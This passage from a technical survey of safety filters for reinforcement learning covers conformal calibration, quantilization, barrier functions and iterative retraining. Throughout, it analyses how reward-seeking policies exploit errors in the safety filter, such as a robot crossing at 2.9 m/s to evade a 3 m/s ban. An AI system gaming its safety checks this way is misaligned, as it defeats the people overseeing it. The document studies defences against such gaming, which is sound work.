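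The designer also has to choose $m$ before knowing which part of $R$ the agent will visit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a margin that covered all past errors may not cover future ones.

### Margins that grow with uncertainty

A uniform margin is too strict wherever the filter is accurate. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, use one that varies with the state and action, much like the upper confidence bounds on cost described earlier. They learn a statistical model of the dynamics that gives a predicted next state $\mu(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$. Any dynamics $f$ that stay within a band around the prediction count as possible:

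$$|f(s,a) - \mu(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the width of the band.

To prepare for the worst of these possibilities, Curi and colleagues imagine an opponent who can move the next state anywhere within the band at every step. They can find the opponent's best strategy with ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation, which gives a pessimistic estimate of the safety cost. They also train a backup policy to keep this cost low while the opponent tries to raise it. At run time, the filter picks, from the actions whose pessimistic cost stays below a threshold, the one closest to the proposed action. If the cost is already above the threshold, the backup policy takes over.

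The safety proof assumes that, with high probability, the band contains the true dynamics at all states and actions at once. A band that is correct at only 99 percent of states does not satisfy this assumption, and reward can lead the agent to the other 1 percent.

In the braking example, suppose the model estimates a braking rate of 4.5 m/s² with an uncertainty of 0.5, and $\beta = 2$. The filter plans for 3.5 m/s² and brakes 14.3 m before the line, which is safe if the true rate is 4. If more data shrinks the uncertainty to 0.1 without correcting the estimate, the filter plans for 4.3 m/s² and brakes at 11.6 m, which is too late at that true rate. An uncertainty of 1.5 makes the filter too conservative. It would plan for 1.5 m/s² and need 33 m, so a vehicle that starts 20 m from the line at 10 m/s would have no action that passes.

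Curi and colleagues tested the filter in two simulated tasks, running 100 episodes of 1,000 steps in each. The first was to control an aircraft's pitch without letting the angle rise above zero. Their filter was the only one of four methods without violations, and its return was comparable to the others'. In the second task, a running robot had to keep its average speed below a limit. The filter again had no violations, but it had a slightly lower return than the two methods that broke the limit.

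The model was an ensemble of five neural networks. Such networks can all make the same wrong prediction, as in the slippery-zone experiment with world models, and the band is then too narrow where it most needs to be wide.

### Conformal calibration step by step

Conformal prediction sets the margin from measured errors. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply it to a reachability filter with a learned value function and a learned fallback policy. The procedure has five steps:

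1. Freeze the value function and the fallback policy, and choose a permitted error rate $\alpha$, such as 10 percent.
2. Collect $n$ states that played no part in training, such as 99.
3. Run the fallback policy from each state and record the value it actually achieves. The state's score is the amount by which the estimate was too high, or zero if it was too low.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 states and $\alpha$ at 10 percent, this is the 90th.
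5. Subtract that score from every future estimate, and accept a proposed action only if the corrected value of the next state is positive.

The guarantee follows from the rank of the next state's score. If that state comes from the same source as the 99 calibration states, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score is at least 90 percent. The argument requires no assumptions about the network or the distribution of its errors, but it does require enough data. With 8 states, the formula would use the ninth smallest of eight scores, so no finite margin qualifies.

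The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage varies from one set of 99 states to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

The guarantee also leaves up to 10 percent of states uncovered, and a policy update can send the agent to them, much as Thind and colleagues' optimizer ended up at points its margin didn't cover. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the new policy's states no longer come from the same source as the calibration states.

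### Calibrated filters and the policies they were tested with

*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) was among the first papers to put a conformal margin into a filter for a reinforcement learning policy. The robot moves among other agents and predicts their paths seven steps ahead. Prediction errors on 1,000 held-out runs set the radius of a circle around each agent's predicted position at each step, and a network learns to follow the robot's original policy while staying outside these circles. In 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, the filter cut collisions from 49 to 10 and raised the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds.

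The method assumes that the robot's actions do not change how the other agents move. Strawn and colleagues checked this indirectly by grouping test runs according to how close the agents came to each other. The prediction errors looked nearly the same in three of the four groups. This is some evidence that close encounters don't disturb the predictions, but it doesn't show what would happen if the robot's policy kept learning.

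The calibration also seems to have had too little data for its stated guarantee. The algorithm divides a 1 percent failure probability among the 80 steps of a run, or 0.0125 percent per step. A finite radius at that level requires at least 7,999 calibration runs, so the finite radii in the experiments probably came from a looser setting.

Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that adding the margin can undermine its own calibration. They collect their calibration states with a filter that has no margin. The margin makes the fallback policy take over earlier, so the filtered system visits different states from those used for calibration.

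They tested this on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake one vehicle and avoid another coming the other way. They trained five value functions that differed only in their random starting weights and calibrated each on 10,000 states. Without a filter, the car violated a constraint in 46 percent of 50 runs. With $\alpha$ at 6 percent, the results were:

| Value function | Margin | Runs with a violation |
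|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |

The filter with the largest margin had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the large margin made the fallback policy take over far from any danger, in states it had rarely seen in training. Another possible explanation is that calibration gives the largest margin to the least accurate value function, which probably comes with a poor fallback policy. However, violations also did not fall steadily when the researchers increased a single filter's margin. With 50 runs per setting, some of that irregularity may be due to chance.

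Combining the five filters gave violations in 4 percent of runs. The combined filter accepts a proposed action if any one of the five corrected values is positive. That is reasonable for the nominal controller, which was designed by hand and does not learn, but a policy that trains for reward would have five chances of finding a false acceptance. If each filter wrongly accepted 1 percent of unsafe actions independently, the combination would accept 4.9 percent.

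To repair the guarantee, a second stage tests the finished system. It freezes the filter and the controller, runs the system from $N$ random starting states and counts the $k$ runs with a violation. The probability that a new run is safe then follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. With 2 violations in 50 runs, its mean is 94 percent. This certificate is valid for the whole run, but only for that controller and that distribution of starting states, so training the controller further would require a new test.

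### Calibrating a cruise-control filter

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) state the circular problem in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*. ACC is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The team measures the error in a simple car model's one-step predictions. With 500 calibration steps and $\alpha$ at 10 percent, the margin is the 451st smallest error, about 0.092 in their units.

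This guarantee covers one step at a time, and an episode has up to 500 steps, so the error could exceed the margin at around 50 of them. A guarantee for the whole episode would have to cover its largest error, which requires calibrating on the maximum error from each episode. But those maxima depend on the filter, because the filter affects which states the car reaches. Changing the margin to match them changes the distribution of episodes, so the new filter needs fresh calibration data or a bound on the shift.

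Zhou and colleagues compared several filters in 2,400 simulated episodes each. The episodes used twelve frozen controllers and two kinds of traffic, and varied the car's weight, the slope and the engine response. An episode counted as safe if the car always kept a distance of at least 3 m plus the distance it travels in 1.5 seconds.

| Filter | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Barrier function with one car model | 74.4% |
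| Fixed calibrated margin | 88.9% |
| Margin and models updated from recent errors | 94.3% |
| Fixed margin about five times as large | 95.3% |
| Barrier function with eight car models | 99.0% |

No car collided under any of the filters. In a comparison that changed only the margin, adding it raised the share of safe episodes by 4.5 percentage points. Adapting the margin online showed no clear benefit over a well-chosen fixed margin. In a separate test, a fixed margin selected on development data gave 162 safe episodes out of 180, and the adaptive method gave 158.

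The best filter required the action to satisfy the barrier condition under all eight car models. This fits the argument that protection depends on the worst case, but the test favored that filter because every combination of weight, slope and engine response tested was one of its eight models. All of these filters brake as hard as possible when no action satisfies their conditions. Zhou and colleagues note that this response may not meet the assumptions of their safety argument.

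The default margin of 0.092 is also smaller than the 0.166 the proof requires, because the spacing rule can magnify a prediction error by up to $\sqrt{3.25}$, or about 1.8. The controllers did not train through the filter, so the results don't show what a learner would do with the remaining errors.

### Widening the margin with each policy update

If a policy changes only a little, its errors may change only a little too. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, turn this into a bound. A car plans its path past a pedestrian whose movements depend on what the car does. The car keeps a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. After each update of its plan, the new radius is

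$$r_{\text{new}} = c + \beta\,\|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}\|$$

where $c$ is the calibrated error under the old plan and the last factor is the largest change in the car's controls at any step. The constant $\beta$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the controls. If $c$ is 0.50 m, $\beta$ is 2 m per unit of policy change, and the change is 0.05, the new radius is 0.60 m.

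The bound holds because changing the plan shifts the pedestrian's path by at most $\beta$ times the size of the change, so the prediction error can grow by at most that amount.

The formula is circular, since the new plan depends on the radius and the radius on the new plan. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality. A quicker one assumes that the plan changes by at most $L$ for each meter of change in the radius. With $\kappa = \beta L$ below 1, and a calibrated error smaller than the present radius, the new radius is

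$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{c + \kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}$$

For example, with a radius of 2 m, a calibrated error of 0.5 m and $\kappa = 0.5$, the radius shrinks to 1 m. If the calibrated error stays the same, the next two radii are 0.67 m and 0.56 m. The car is very cautious at first and becomes less so as it collects data.

In their simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues ran each plan 1,000 times before updating it and aimed for the predicted region to cover 90 percent of the pedestrian's paths. Their method maintained this coverage while the region's radius shrank to about 0.78 m. When they recalibrated after each update without correcting for the policy change, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. A margin calibrated once, without the car, stayed at about 0.54 m and also covered almost no paths. The simulated pedestrian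 steps away from the car, so a path outside the predicted region does not necessarily mean a collision.

In a second test, a quadcopter flew among five others, and the radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m. None of the methods had a collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among similar vehicles, so the policy updates changed their behavior very little. This makes the test less informative about the correction.

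The method needs a starting radius known to be safe and a valid $\beta$. For a car and a pedestrian, $\beta$ comes from how strongly each responds to the other. For a learned filter, $\beta$ would also have to bound how fast the filter's error changes from state to state, and a network's error can change abruptly. If the dynamics jump, for example where a dry road turns to ice, there may be no valid finite $\beta$.

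The correction also accumulates over policy updates until the next recalibration. In the first example, 100 updates of 0.05 without recalibration would widen the radius from 0.50 m to 10.5 m, so a reinforcement learning agent that updates its policy thousands of times would have to stop often to collect new data.

### Barriers that keep the system near its data

The other approach is to limit how far the policy may move. This can cap the ratio $C$, introduced earlier, of how often a new policy visits the filter's errors to how often the policy that generated the test data did.

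Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a barrier function that is positive on states like those in a set of safe demonstrations and negative elsewhere. They have no examples of unsafe states, so they generate stand-ins:

- A network learns which actions the demonstrator tends to take in each state.
- From each recorded state, the method draws random actions and keeps the ones that the demonstrator would have been very unlikely to take.
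- A learned dynamics model predicts where each of these actions would lead one step later, and the barrier function learns to be negative there.

The resulting filter works like any other barrier filter. It can also work from camera images, because the method learns a compressed state and its dynamics. Castañeda and colleagues report that in two simulated tasks it greatly reduced drift away from the demonstrations and made both systems safer.

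The filter treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, so it rejects safe actions that nobody demonstrated. It also assumes that the demonstrations contain no state from which failure is already unavoidable. If a demonstrator often took a corner too fast and the recording stopped before the crash, the barrier would accept those states as familiar. Because the barrier is an imperfect network, a policy that trains through it can still find unfamiliar states that the barrier misjudges as familiar.

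### Conformal policy control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the action probabilities directly. They start from a safe reference policy $\pi_0$ and a policy $\pi$ that has trained for reward, and combine them:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid s) \propto \min\{\pi(a \mid s),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid s)\}$$

Here $\beta$ caps how much more likely an action can be than under the reference policy. A small $\beta$ gives a policy close to the reference policy, and a large one gives a policy close to the trained policy. The table shows the effect of $\beta = 5$ on a car that can take a corner in three ways.

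| Action | Reference policy | Trained policy | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 89.9% | 5% | 9.9% |
| Brisk | 10% | 45% | 89.1% |
| Too fast, but the filter accepts it | 0.1% | 50% | 1.0% |

The combined policy keeps most of the speed and enters the gap in 1 percent of cases instead of 50. That is still ten times the reference rate, even though $\beta$ is 5, because the capped probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

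The method uses data from the reference policy to decide how large $\beta$ can be. It estimates the combined policy's risk by weighting each recorded outcome by how much more or less likely it would be under that policy. Picking the largest $\beta$ that looks safe would favor values whose risk the data happens to underestimate, so the method starts with the smallest $\beta$ and raises it step by step. It adds a penalty for the unseen next case to the estimated risk and stops before the total first exceeds the user's limit $\alpha$.

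If losses lie between 0 and $B$, the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would change, on average, if one calibration case were different. The proof requires a reference policy whose true risk is at most $\alpha$. It also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations in practice.

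The experiments applied the method to choosing training data for regression models and to designing token sequences that stand in for proteins. In the second task, a small language model learned from feedback over several rounds. Without the method, more than 80 percent of the model's sequences soon broke the constraint, while the method kept the rate near the chosen limit.

Both tasks consist of separate decisions. In driving, each action affects which state comes next, and the probability ratios multiply over a run. If every action in a 200-step run can be 1.1 times as likely as under the reference policy, a particular run can be up to $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, times as likely. A cap on the ratio therefore puts almost no limit on where a long run can go unless the designer applies it to whole runs rather than individual actions.

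### Quantilization

A quantilizer, introduced earlier as a remedy for extremal Goodhart, limits the policy by sampling from the best fraction $q$ of a trusted base policy's options. For any event $E$, such as entering the gap,

$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(E) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(E \text{ and the option is in the best fraction } q)}{q} \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(E)}{q}$$

The best options have a total probability of $q$ under the base policy, so picking only from them raises the probability of each by a factor of $1/q$. With $q = 0.01$, an option with a base probability of one in 100,000 is picked with a probability of at most one in 1,000. This bound doesn't depend on how large the filter's errors are, so it holds for heavy-tailed errors too.

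The quantilizer reaches the bound when every gap option is among the options with the highest reward, which tends to happen when the reward is for speed. In the braking example, the untrained policy brakes too late on about 0.6 percent of its runs, and those runs are the fastest. A quantilizer that picks from the fastest 1 percent of runs would overshoot the line about 62 percent of the time, and one that picks from the fastest 10 percent would overshoot about 6 percent of the time.

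The bound also weakens when a run has many decisions. A base policy that enters the gap once in 100,000 steps does so in at most 0.2 percent of 200-step runs. Picking from the best 1 percent of whole runs raises the bound to 20 percent. Quantilizing each step separately does not fix this, because the base rate is an average over the base policy's own states, and the rate may be much higher in the states the quantilizer reaches.

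### Lost reward and unsafe base policies

These limits can reduce the reward a policy earns. If the best safe behavior is one that the base policy almost never shows, such as merging onto a highway, the limits rule it out along with the dangerous behavior.

Some of the lost reward was never safely available, because a policy can beat the best safe return only by entering the gap. Allowing more optimization can also add little reward. If the base policy's rewards are normally distributed, options from the best 1 percent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and options from the best 0.1 percent average about 3.4. Moving from the best 1 percent to the best 0.1 percent therefore raises the risk bound tenfold but the average reward by only about 0.7 standard deviations.

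In some of Prinster and colleagues' experiments, the limited policy did better than the unlimited one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on designs that broke the constraint. But in the sequence task, this happened only when the tolerated violation rate was above 60 percent, which is far too high for a car. None of these arguments helps if the base policy is poor at the task.

A more serious objection is that the limits fail if the base policy already enters the gap. The braking quantilizer shows how quickly a small base rate grows. Prinster and colleagues reply that the reference policy doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its risk stays below the user's tolerance. If little is known about what is safe, the user can set a loose tolerance, which weakens the guarantee.

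Another reply is that the base policy's violation rate is much easier to measure than the largest error a future policy could reach. The base policy doesn't change, so its test runs come from the same distribution as its later runs. If $n$ independent test decisions produce no violation, the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 decisions without a violation, which is feasible in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

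A filter lowers the base policy's rate of unsafe actions, and the limit caps how much the new policy can multiply that rate. Suppose the base policy proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 decisions and the filter blocks 99 percent of these. Gap actions, the unsafe ones the filter misses, then occur once in 100,000 decisions, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ raises that to at most one in 1,000. The filter's error rate on the base policy's data is informative here because the limit keeps the new policy close to that data. To earn more reward than the limit allows, the designer needs a better base policy and has to test that policy and the filter again on the states it visits.

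## Retraining the filter on the states the policy visits

Testing a filter on the states a new policy visits also produces the data needed to correct the filter. If the policy has found an unsafe action that the filter accepts, the designer can label the action unsafe, retrain the filter on it, and train the policy again. The policy's search for reward then helps the designer by exposing the filter errors that lead to higher reward.

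### The loop

The loop starts with a filter $\phi_1$, trained on whatever data is available. Round $i$ has six steps:

1. Train a policy $\pi_i$ for reward through the filter $\phi_i$, which stays frozen.
2. Run $\pi_i$ through $\phi_i$ and record the states it visits, the actions the filter accepts, and any violations.
3. Label each accepted action as safe or unsafe.
4. Add the labeled pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
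5. Train the next filter, $\phi_{i+1}$, on the combined data.
6. Stop if step 3 found no unsafe action. Otherwise start the next round.

Step 3 is the hardest, because the violation often comes long after the action that made it certain. With a deterministic simulator, the designer can start at the crash and go back one state at a time, checking whether any sequence of actions would still have avoided it. The unsafe action is the one taken in the last state from which the crash was avoidable. In the braking example, that state is at the 12.5 m mark.

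### Dataset aggregation

The loop has the same form as an older method from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded examples. Suppose the program makes a mistake in 0.1 percent of the states that the expert visits. A mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. Over 100 steps, it could average about 5 mistakes instead of 0.1, and that average grows with the square of the run's length.

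In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program runs its current policy, the expert labels the states the policy visited with the correct actions, and the program retrains on all the data collected so far. They proved that after enough rounds, at least one of the learned policies has a low error rate on the states it visits itself. That rate depends on how well a single policy could have fitted all the collected data.

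The proof treats each round as a move in a game, and the argument carries over to filters. Let $\ell_i(\phi)$ be the error rate of a filter $\phi$ on the data from round $i$. A learning method has no regret if its average error over $N$ rounds approaches that of the best single filter chosen in hindsight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\phi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\phi}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\phi) + r_N, \qquad r_N \to 0$$

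The left side averages each filter's error on the states visited by the policy trained through it. Ordinary test data does not measure this error. The inequality holds whatever states the policies visit, even if reward leads every policy straight to the current filter's errors.

The guarantee requires correct labels and a filter that can fit all the data at once. The error rate must include false rejections, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would have no errors. Known no-regret methods, including retraining on all the data, rely on conditions such as convex losses, which neural networks don't satisfy. The guarantee covers the average over rounds, so the last filter may be worse than an earlier one, and even a low error rate allows some violations.

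### When the loop ends

The loop ends when the highest-reward policy that the filter accepts is truly safe. The filter may still have errors, but none that would earn the policy more reward.

To bound the number of rounds this takes, divide the gap into separate regions, such as one corner taken too fast and one merge made too late. Assume that training finds the best policy in every round, that the labels are correct, and that retraining closes every region the policy entered and changes nothing else. Let $R_k$ be the highest return of any policy that enters region $k$, and $J_{\text{safe}}$ the best return of a safe policy that the filter accepts. The trained policy enters region $k$ only if $R_k > J_{\text{safe}}$, and each round with a violation closes at least one such region, so there are at most as many of these rounds as there are such regions. One more round, without a violation,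 confirms that the process has finished.

The warehouse robot that avoids a ban on crossing at 3 m/s by crossing at 2.9 m/s shows how generalization affects the number of retraining rounds. Suppose every crossing is unsafe, the robot's speed varies in steps of 0.1 m/s, and each step down reduces the reward by 0.2 points. The safe detour earns 7 points, so the 14 speeds from 2.9 down to 1.6 m/s all earn more. If each round blocks only the speed that the robot used, the loop takes 14 rounds. If each label also blocks all speeds within 0.5 m/s, the loop takes three rounds, because the robot tries 2.9, 2.3 and 1.7 m/s and then takes the detour.

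With a continuous range of speeds, a filter that blocks only exact repeats would never finish, so the loop depends on the filter generalizing from each label. But each label covers a smaller share of the space in higher dimensions. Suppose a label blocks everything within 0.25 in each variable, and the profitable part of the gap is a cube with sides of length 1. Each new violation must differ from every earlier one by more than 0.25 in some variable, so there can be at most $4^d$ violations in $d$ dimensions, which is 16 for two variables, 4,096 for six and about 17 billion for seventeen. These are worst cases, and a network that learns the right rule from a few examples would need far fewer rounds.

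Retraining can also create new errors, because changing a network's weights to correct one region changes its output elsewhere. If each round removes one profitable region and creates $\rho$ new ones on average, a filter with $K$ such regions needs about $K/(1-\rho)$ rounds. With $K = 10$, this is 20 rounds for $\rho = 0.5$ and 100 for $\rho = 0.9$. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, the number of profitable regions doesn't shrink on average. New false rejections also add rounds, because blocking the warehouse robot's detour would make slower crossings worthwhile too.

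Training may miss a region where the policy could gain reward by exploiting the filter's errors. A round may then produce no violations, and the designer may stop the loop too early. Training several new policies from different random seeds before stopping makes this less likely. The designer also has to resume the loop when the task reward changes, because exploiting errors in other regions may then increase reward.

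### Labels from real violations

The most direct labels come from actual violations. Shperberg and colleagues tested their table of catastrophic actions in a grid where an agent walks to a goal and some tiles may contain lava. The agent could see an identifier for the current layout but not the lava itself, so it couldn't use a mistake in one layout to avoid lava in another. It earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava.

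The agent with the table was the only one to settle on the optimal behavior, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other method repeated one within the first 200 episodes, and several learned to hardly move. Ten agents that shared one table reached the optimal policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables. When the goal could be in any of three corners, the other methods all learned not to move, while the agent with the table found the optimal policy after 30,000 steps on average. The table helped because a record of catastrophic actions stays valid when the goal changes. But each entry requires one real catastrophe, and Shperberg and colleagues assumed that the agent is told which action caused it. They suggest that experts could supply this information, as they already do after aviation accidents.

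A shield can also learn the probability of harm from ordinary transitions. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts transitions as it trains, and these counts give each probability an interval, which narrows with more visits. Every 1,000 episodes, software recomputes the shield, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals. In a task that rewarded flying close to a gravity well, the final policy trained without a shield crashed in 99.2 percent of episodes. With the adaptive shield, the rate was 3.9 percent, close to the 4.5 percent for a shield computed from the true probabilities.

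Learning from visited states can also lead a shield to favor a riskier route. Suppose the agent has often taken a route with a true risk of 8 percent, so the estimated interval for that risk runs from 7 to 9 percent. Another route has a true risk of 2 percent, but the agent has hardly tried it, so the interval runs from 0 to 40 percent. A shield that assumes the worst will prefer the first route, because its upper bound is 9 percent rather than 40. The researchers attribute the slightly riskier behavior in their aircraft environment to this effect, because the agent had visited profitable states more often than others.

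If the filter wrongly rejects an action, the agent never executes it, so no data can show that it was safe. The adaptive method addresses this by picking a random action on 5 percent of steps, which can include actions that the shield forbids. This exploration also causes some violations.

### Labels from a learned model

A designer can avoid most of this harm by letting the violations happen in a model. Luo and Ma's *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) introduced CRABS, which aims for no violations during training. It starts with a safe policy that earns almost no reward. In each round, it collects runs with a noisy version of the current policy, falling back on the policy itself if none of the noisy actions looks safe. It then fits an ensemble of dynamics models to the data, trains a barrier function for the policy, and improves the policy's reward while keeping it certified by the barrier.

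To train the barrier, CRABS searches the certified region for states where at least one of the models predicts that the policy will leave the region. It corrects the barrier at the worst of these states, so training does not require real failures. As the data grows, the models agree more closely on the possible next states, and the certified region can expand.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with a pendulum or a cart that balances a pole. In three of them, the reward encouraged the policy to approach the safety limit. For example, one task gave more reward the farther the pole swung but counted a nearly horizontal pole as a violation. CRABS had no violations in four runs on each task, while earlier methods had up to several hundred. A variant with a fixed, hand-designed function instead of a learned barrier had many violations and got little reward. That function didn't satisfy the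 barrier condition, so the test shows the harm from using an invalid filter rather than the benefit of retraining a valid one.

The safety argument requires the true next state to lie within the range of the models' predictions. Luo and Ma approximate that range with the predictions of a few networks, so their method would not detect an error that all the networks share. Their tasks had only two to four state variables, and they expect larger systems to need much more data for an accurate model.

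Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar loop to a larger system. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a filter entirely in a learned model and treats uncertain predictions as failures, much as UNISafe does. The filter earns 1 point for every step in states that are both safe and certain, and loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ points when the run leaves them. A run that lasts $T$ steps before it fails is then worth

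$$\frac{1-2\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of zero corresponds to a failure after about 69 steps. A small penalty for restrictiveness keeps the filter from blocking more than it needs to.

Because a network is most accurate where it has the most data, Eisele and colleagues start some simulated runs from states in failed runs, where the filter still makes errors, and others from states in high-reward runs, where too much caution would lose the most reward. The proposed actions come partly from the previous round's policy and partly from random noise, so the filter trains against both reward-seeking and arbitrary behavior. Once the filter passes a test in the model, a new policy trains through it, and the data from its runs improves the model for the next round. Both networks start from scratch in each round.

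In ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with. On a task in which a cart with a pole had to reach a goal at the edge of what was physically possible, it failed at most once per run and earned more reward than the other safe methods. On a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, its reward matched that of a Lagrangian method. A method without any safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks. On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR failed more often when its simulated runs started only from ordinary states.

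This is good evidence that retraining can keep a filter working as the policy learns to maximize reward, since Eisele and colleagues counted failures while training a policy for reward with the filter in place. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from repeating the loop, because the first filter already avoided uncertain states. On the walking robot, reward stopped improving after early rounds, which they attribute to the difficulty of expanding the well-modeled region in high dimensions.

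Labels from a model also depend on how far ahead it looks. In one of the adaptive shielding tasks, an agent chose between a safe road and a dangerous one with higher reward, each 100 steps long. With a shield that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. Looking at least 100 steps ahead reduced the rate to zero.

### Labels from near misses

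A real system can also supply labels without crashing if a monitor detects danger before harm occurs. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses a learned barrier function as the warning signal. The monitor flags a state if it is unsafe, if the barrier is negative there, or if the barrier is falling faster than its condition allows. A predictive version estimates how soon each of these could happen, given a limit on acceleration, and can flag a state in advance. The method then retrains both the policy and the barrier on the flagged states.

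The test used a simulated drone flying through a city among 1,024 other drones, with 1,000 monitored flights for retraining. For comparison, a simple monitor flagged only states that were already unsafe.

| Retraining data | Flagged states | Time in safe states | Time the barrier's rate condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | not measured |
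| Barrier violations too | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| Predicted violations, first setting | 146 | 99.06% | 90.11% |
| Predicted violations, most sensitive setting | 1,000 | 99.09% | 91.67% |

Warnings from the barrier cut the time in unsafe states to 0.87 percent, compared with 3.39 percent for the simple monitor, while using fewer flagged states. Using only 146 predicted violations worked nearly as well. Near misses are probably more useful than crashes because the policy can learn from them where it still has time to act.

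Yu and colleagues give no guarantee that the repaired policy is better than the original, though they never saw one that was worse. They recommend starting with a policy that is already safe at least 90 percent of the time. Their policy learns to reach a destination and satisfy the barrier, and it has no separate reward that would draw it to the barrier's errors. The experiment therefore tests labeling and retraining, but not whether the filter can keep up with a reward-seeking policy. The monitor also bases its warnings on the barrier being repaired, so if the barrier is wrong but consistent along a run, the monitor flags nothing until the run reaches an unsafe state.

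### An adversary that causes failures

A reward-maximizing policy finds only the errors that increase its reward on the current task. To find others, a designer can train an adversary in simulation solely to cause safety violations. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) uses this approach for a touchdown game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2-by-3-meter field. Each robot tries to reach the other's end line, and it loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

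Before training on the game itself, a robot learns to stay safe while a simulated opponent learns to make it fail. This produces a safety critic, a fallback policy and a model of the worst opponent. The filter takes the opponent's action from the worst-case model, uses the critic to search for the safe action closest to the one the task policy proposes, and switches to the fallback policy if it finds none. The filter then stays frozen while two task policies train against each other, with their actions passing through it.

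Wu and colleagues report that their policies have low "exploitability", a game-theory measure of how much a player can lose to an opponent who knows its weaknesses. They estimate it as the net win rate of the strongest opponent they tested, which is the share of games the opponent won minus the share it lost. This was 0.11 for their method and 0.54 to 0.75 for eight others. Exploitability does not measure whether a policy exploits its filter's errors. A policy could have low exploitability and still win by using its own filter's false acceptances, provided they seldom made it lose a game.

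The safety results are more informative about the filter. In the symmetric game, policies trained through the filter avoided violations in 90 percent of games. Policies from four other methods, trained with safety penalties or constraints and given the same filter only afterwards, did so in 84.3 to 91.5 percent. In a version with one attacker and one defender, the policies trained through the filter were safe in 87.9 percent of games and the others in 69.1 to 76.6 percent. If training through the filter had led policies to many of the filter's errors, they should have been less safe than the others. The comparison is indirect, however, because the others often proposed unsafe actions in states where their training had not prepared them for corrections. The study also did not distinguish violations caused by false acceptances from those that an aggressive opponent had made unavoidable.

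This adversary controls the opponent, and the filter trains on states that arise when the robot is only trying to stay safe. A robot that is trying to score may visit other states. A designer could also train an adversary that proposes the robot's actions to the filter and earns reward only for violations. If the best such adversary cannot cause a violation, no task reward can lead a policy to one from the same starting states. This stopping condition is stronger than the loop's own, but it takes longer to reach because the designer must also correct the filter's errors in regions that no task would reward.

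### How retraining can fail

A filter trained only on the latest policy's data can forget earlier violations. Suppose the gap has two high-reward regions, A and B. The policy uses A, the filter learns to block it, and the policy moves to B. If the next round's data contains only B, the filter may start to accept A again, and the policy can alternate between them indefinitely. Keeping the data from every round retains the old violations, but their share of the data shrinks. If the first round produced 100 violations and each round adds 100,000 pairs, those violations are 0.002 percent of the data after 50 rounds. The filter can misclassify all of them with almost no effect on its average error, unless the designer gives them extra weight.

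*FAITH* uses a large replay buffer, a store of past transitions, to counter forgetting. Its task policy learns only from fresh runs, while the safety critic, the backup policy and the filter also learn from the buffer. The buffer holds earlier unsafe transitions and those near the edge of the safe set, so the critic keeps training on them after the task policy stops visiting them. The method also runs the backup policy for part of some episodes and stores the resulting transitions, because the critic's targets depend on actions that the task policy may never take. A fixed-size buffer only delays forgetting, since new data eventually replaces the old. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining a network with a table that never deletes a recorded mistake.

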